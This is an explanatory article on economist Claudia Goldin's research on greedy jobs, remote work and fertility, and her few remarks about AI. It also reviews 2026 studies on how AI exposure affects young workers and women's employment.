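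Reeves's institute found that college-educated American fathers did 4.4 hours more housework and child care a week in the three years to 2024 than in the three years to 2019, often by cutting back on paid work. That narrowed the gap with college-educated mothers by 26 percent, to 12.7 hours a week. Reeves proposes a test of Goldin's argument: if she is right, births among these couples should rise within five to ten years.

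### Working from home and having children

Remote work might help sooner, by making it easier for either parent to combine a job with child care. Steven Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) examine this in three ways in *Work from Home and Fertility*. They first surveyed people in 38 countries about where they work, how many children they have and how many more they plan. When both partners work from home at least one day a week, women have or plan to have 0.32 more children than when neither does, after adjusting for age, education, employment and other differences. In the United States, the figure is 0.47.

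Some of this must reflect parents choosing jobs that let them stay home, and people don't always have the children they plan. So Davis and colleagues also asked American workers how a lasting change in their own work arrangements would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan 0.15 more children if they became able to work from home, and 0.10 fewer if they lost that option.

The third approach compares actual births with changes in job advertisements between 2017–19 and 2023–24 for each occupation in each state. Among women who were 25 to 40 in 2019, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of advertisements offering remote work was associated with a 4.5 percent rise in the yearly birth rate. This is the most convincing of the three approaches because few of these women can have chosen their occupation in anticipation of a pandemic, but pay or job security may also have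 improved in the occupations where remote work grew. If the whole association is causal, the lasting increase in remote work led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024, around 2 percent of the total.

In the March version of the paper, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) estimated that all work from home, including what existed before the pandemic, contributed 291,000 births a year. They based this larger figure on the survey comparison. They also found that the first day at home was associated with having more children, with no sign of a further increase for each additional day. This finding favors hybrid schedules, which Goldin also favors.

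The results provide less evidence about fathers. Before adjustments, women with partners in the 38 countries had or planned 2.09 children when neither partner worked from home, 2.43 when only the woman did and 2.55 when both did. Most of the difference is associated with whether the woman herself works from home. Remote work may therefore raise births mainly by making it easier for her to combine paid work and child care, rather than by making couples more equal.

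When Charter asked Goldin about the finding on couples who both work from home, she repeated that parents can't pay others to do everything, and described a "rat race" among her friends to get children onto the right soccer team and into the right schools. She said involving both parents takes an enormous weight off one person, "which is generally the mother". She didn't comment on the numbers or on whether remote work was the cause.

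### The basketball players' contract

Some women's pay has little to do with hours or children. In March 2024 the players' union of the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA) asked Goldin to advise it on negotiating a new contract. Harvard's *A Nobel laureate’s assist to women’s basketball pros* reports her reply that she had turned down many hundreds of requests because she wouldn't have learned anything from them, but "would learn something interesting" from this one. She accepted on condition that the union didn't pay her, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claudia Goldin and the WNBA* (2026).

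The WNBA and its players' union reached a deal in March 2026 that gave players a raise of nearly 400 percent and an average salary above $580,000. The contract runs through 2032, and 31 players will earn more than $1 million this season, according to AP's *WNBA and players' union complete long-form CBA*. The players won this raise by bargaining with the league, without a matching increase in their hours. Goldin's theory of greedy jobs leaves out this kind of bargaining. It is impossible to tell how much of the raise the players owe to her, because the union had hired a set of advisers and went into the talks with more clout and visibility than ever before, as Sports Illustrated's *WNBA Players Association have Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin on their side* reported.

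## What she has said about AI, and what her research implies

Goldin has said very little about AI in public. Her fullest remark comes from the March 2026 interview with Charter. When the interviewer noted that workplaces were full of talk about AI transforming jobs and began to ask how this looked from where she sat, Goldin replied, "From where I sit, one of my best friends is ChatGPT," and explained that it saves her a lot of time looking things up.

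Goldin said she used ChatGPT to find sources for a book that draws on an immense amount of material. Before, she would have sat in the library asking three undergraduates which Montana case to read. She said she never accepts ChatGPT's answers on trust, and clicks through to read the Congressional Record, the Federal Register or the court decision herself.

In this story, a chatbot does a task undergraduates used to do, while an experienced scholar still checks the result. Some economists think AI is changing junior jobs in general the same way, but Goldin didn't draw that conclusion. When Charter next asked what concerned her about the economic picture for women, she talked about the divide between socially liberal and conservative women and didn't return to AI.

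Her other known remark about AI was a joke on the American radio quiz *Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!* She appeared on the show in March 2024, around the date of the Harvard Department of Economics' notice, *Professor Claudia Goldin Appears on NPR's Wait Wait Don't Tell Me* (2024). She had asked a chatbot to interview her, and its responses implied that she was into competitive yodeling, according to *Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin asks a ChatBot to interview her*, a summary of the show by the Georgia radio station GPB.

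In these interviews Goldin doesn't say whether AI will create or destroy jobs, which skills it will reward or how it will affect the gender earnings gap. AI didn't come up in her December 2023 interview with the Nobel organization in Stockholm (*Transcript from an interview with Claudia Goldin*, 2023) or in Steven Davis's August 2025 interview with her for the Hoover Institution. When she told Marketplace in October 2023 that a "huge technological change" was a step forward for women, she was talking about remote work.

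### Her reluctance to predict

"I do not predict the future and I do not give people advice," Goldin said in TIME's *Nobel Prize-Winning Economist Claudia Goldin* (2024), when asked what she would tell women who want both a career and a family. She then advised finding a partner who wants what you want. She also tells her students that they hem themselves in by thinking too much about their future.

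She gave Davis a similar answer when he asked whether men in countries such as Korea and Japan would gradually adapt to women's new opportunities. She said she hated predicting the future, which was why she was an economic historian, and added, "I am even bad at predicting the past."

Later Davis asked how far technology might ease the mismatch between what men and women want, and Goldin recalled two misjudgments. As a young child, she wrongly assumed that there would be artificial wombs by the time she grew up, so women wouldn't have to bear children. When someone later showed her the idea of a phone that fits in a pocket, she asked, "why would I ever want that?" The phone turned out to matter a great deal for the jobs she studies, because it lets a client reach a lawyer at dinner and a school nurse reach a parent at the office.

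Goldin sometimes breaks her rule on subjects she has studied closely. She expects remote work to eventually reduce the need for greedy jobs, and she told Davis that pulling back from gender equality would probably lower birth rates further. She hasn't made an exception for AI.

### What education does

She has said more about education. "First and foremost, it gives you the skills," she told UBS, adding that it may also show other people what you can do, which economists call signaling. She was explaining how American women gained enough education to enter white-collar work in large numbers in the 1910s and 1920s. As they did, the stigma against married women working weakened and often disappeared.

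A signal matters most to people whom employers tend to doubt. Goldin said nobody had seen a tenured woman in Harvard's economics department before she arrived, and that people who have never seen a woman in a position may doubt that a woman can do it.

AI could affect both functions of a degree, though Goldin hasn't discussed this. If a chatbot can do what a graduate learned to do, the skill is worth less to an employer. A degree could also become a weaker signal to employers if students rely on chatbots to earn it, or a stronger one if every applicant can now send a polished letter and employers need another way to tell applicants apart.

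Goldin also worries about what students choose to study. In Stockholm she said that many young men choose economics, and many young women avoid it, because they mistake it for finance. Students often decide before college, based on what they hear at the breakfast table or read in the news. She helped devise a program to give first-year students a better idea of what economists do. *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, an Axios article by Adkins (2026), cites a LinkedIn figure showing that women made up only 26 percent of American hires into AI occupations in 2025. Similar early choices may help explain that low share.

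### AI in the race between education and technology

Goldin hasn't applied her framework of a race between education and technology to AI in these interviews, so the following is an inference from it. Technology has usually raised the relative demand for graduates, which pushes up the college wage premium, but the framework also allows technology to lower that demand. AI would raise demand if graduates used it to take on more of the economy's work, as they did with computers. It would lower demand if it did the writing, analysis and programming that employers used to hire graduates to do, or helped people without degrees do that work.

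Suppose the relative supply of graduates grows by 2 log points a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.6, close to the estimate by Autor, Goldin and Katz. Azar and colleagues estimate a log wage premium of 0.575 in 2026, which means graduates earn about 78 percent more than other workers. The demand growth rates in the table are made up.

| Yearly change in relative demand for graduates | Premium after ten years | How much more graduates earn |
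|---|---|---|
| Up 4 log points | 0.70 | 101% |
| Up 2 log points | 0.575 | 78% |
| No change | 0.45 | 57% |
| Down 1 log point | 0.39 | 47% |

Students would probably respond to falling demand. If enough of them decided against college that relative supply stopped growing, the premium in the last row would fall only to 0.51, and graduates would still earn 67 percent more than other workers. The premium is a ratio, so it can fall because graduates' pay drops or because other workers' pay catches up, and the formula doesn't show which has happened.

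A lower college wage premium would probably hurt women's average earnings slightly more than men's, because more women have degrees. Goldin told TIME that about 45 percent of young American women will graduate from college. Women earn 58 percent of bachelor's degrees, which implies that about a third of young men will graduate. If men and women with the same education earned the same, women would earn about 7 percent more than men on average at today's premium, and about 5 percent more at the premium in the last row of the table. Women actually earn less than men, for reasons Goldin has spent her career studying, and the lower premium would reduce their earnings relative to men's by roughly another 2 percent.

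At the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2025, Katz said many people see technological advance, from computerization to the emergence of AI, as a cause of rising inequality. He also pointed to evidence that major technologies such as electricity and computers have often favored more educated workers. But he noted that wages also depend on the supply of skills, trade, immigration, unions and minimum wages. Goldin may not share all of these views.

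The history Katz describes would suggest the top row of the table, but the latest wage data suggest one of the bottom two, since Azar and colleagues find that relative demand for college workers is now falling. However, AI can't be the whole explanation, because the college wage premium had already stopped rising around 2015, well before chatbots were in wide use.

### What AI could do to greedy jobs

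Goldin's other main idea also allows for opposite outcomes. Shared records helped make pharmacists good substitutes for one another. AI that summarizes every meeting and finds every promise made to a client could do the same for lawyers or bankers, which would give firms less reason to pay extra for one person's long hours. AI could also shorten those hours. If the greedy job in the earlier example took 50 hours a week instead of 60, still at $80 an hour, it would pay $200,000 a year, and couple equity would cost $100,000 instead of $140,000.

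But a client may still want to talk to the one person she trusts. If AI lets that person handle twice as many clients, she will be even harder for the firm to replace. AI could also weaken demand for the flexible job. If that job's pay fell from $50 to $40 an hour while the greedy job's pay stayed the same, couple equity would cost $160,000. The outcome depends partly on how firms organize the work. Goldin's advice to Charter about building teams of substitutes would apply with or without AI.

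A third implication is that extremely fast growth from AI could widen the disagreement between men and women over family size. Goldin told Davis that in countries that grew very rapidly, "traditions change much more slowly than do technologies and the economies". In her model of desired family size, using the same illustrative numbers as before, men would want 15 percent more children than women if incomes doubled in a generation, and 25 percent more if they tripled. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because her main cases are countries where families had recently left the countryside and brought its customs with them.

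### Young workers and recent graduates

The evidence on employment is more direct, particularly for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. They find no evidence of widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do or change many tasks, is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less-exposed occupations. They find no such gap for experienced workers.

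The 19 percent figure is the employment gap between young workers in exposed and less-exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers. If employment rises to 110 in the less-exposed group and falls to 89 in the exposed group, the exposed group ends up 19 percent smaller than the other, but total employment has dropped by only one person. Some of the 11 missing from the exposed group may have taken other work, and firms may have hired fewer newcomers without firing anyone.

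Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. This contrast with young workers is the most informative part of the result, because a general fall in demand for customer service, for example, should have hurt older representatives too. SIEPR adds that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing doesn't quite fit an explanation based on AI alone, because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

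Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find much less cause for alarm. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with that of earlier summers, because it is especially high at that time of year. It didn't spike in 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' rate, but there was still no significant increase.

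Both studies can be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure which occupations young people work in, while Fairlie and Wu measure whether recent graduates can find any work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a sales assistant would widen the gap in the first study but not count as unemployed in the second. She might earn less for years, and neither measure would show it.

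Fairlie and Wu also tested whether graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to AI exposure or to the availability of remote work in each occupation. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, so some of what looks like an effect of AI could come from firms' reluctance to train beginners remotely, the problem that Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found among software engineers.

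A slow start to a career could matter more for women, because a woman who spends two years looking for a suitable first job has less time to establish herself before she has any children.

### Women's jobs and AI exposure

The clearest evidence of a difference between men and women comes from the Pew Research Center. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares average employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years between. Pew scored 480 occupations for AI exposure on a scale from 0 to 3.5. The table gives Adkins's figures for the change in employment associated with each additional point.

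| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including two-year degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

The estimates for people with four-year degrees aren't statistically significant, so the gap between the sexes comes from workers without such degrees. Women in this group often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. AI can do a larger share of the tasks in those jobs than in driving trucks, building houses or moving freight, which men more often do. The men's gains in highly exposed jobs apply to a fairly small share of men without degrees, so the large percentages in the table exaggerate how much men as a whole have benefited.

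Goldin's theory of greedy jobs explains little of this pattern, because couples who must choose between a law partnership and a flexible job mostly have degrees, and Pew finds no difference among graduates. Her history of women's white-collar work is more relevant. If AI replaces many secretaries and receptionists, it will remove the kind of jobs that once opened the labor market to women.

In the race framework, this would raise the relative demand for graduates, because the women losing ground don't have degrees. Weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations could lower that demand, to the extent that those jobs usually go to graduates. The two effects may therefore move the college wage premium in opposite directions.

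Pew's comparison can't show that AI caused any of this. The earlier period ended about three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the decline in exposed occupations would include any secretarial work lost in the meantime for other reasons, such as older office software and the pandemic. Smith writes that it is too early to tell whether AI will reduce or increase jobs in the long run. The headline on Adkins's article, that women's jobs are more vulnerable to AI, is a reasonable inference from the jobs that women without degrees hold, but a weaker guide to what AI has already done. Goldin defended this kind of descriptive work in Stockholm. She said students are obsessed with identifying causes, which may be the gold standard but isn't always possible, and that they may be asking the wrong question until they have observed what happened.

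Pew's figures also show that exposure alone doesn't determine who loses work. Using a model, Pew estimates that total employment grew by 9.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and shrank by about 2.6 percent in the least exposed. In the most exposed occupations, men's employment grew by 17.8 percent and women's by 0.5 percent.

An exposure score measures tasks, while employment also depends on how much customers buy. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of a firm's ten customer service representatives, the firm can serve the same customers with seven. But if the cheaper service attracts 43 percent more business, the firm needs all ten again, and if business grows by more than that, it will hire. The model in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (2026) similarly separates a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks of each type of worker. Demand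 can rise for some workers and fall for others in the same firm. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

People who lose their jobs differ in how easily they can find another. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes work by Manning and Aguirre that treats the ability to adapt to job loss separately from exposure to AI. Savings, other skills and nearby employers could all affect how well a receptionist copes with losing a job.

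Care at home could also affect how women fare. In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that AI is likely to deepen existing inequalities unless someone intervenes. They write that women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own competence lower and see more risk in it, and that unpaid care leaves them less time to learn. When women use AI, others judge them less competent for it. The report is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many jobs women will lose, but its point about time fits closely with Goldin's research. Two receptionists with the same exposure score may have very different prospects if one can spend her evenings retraining and the other is on call at home.
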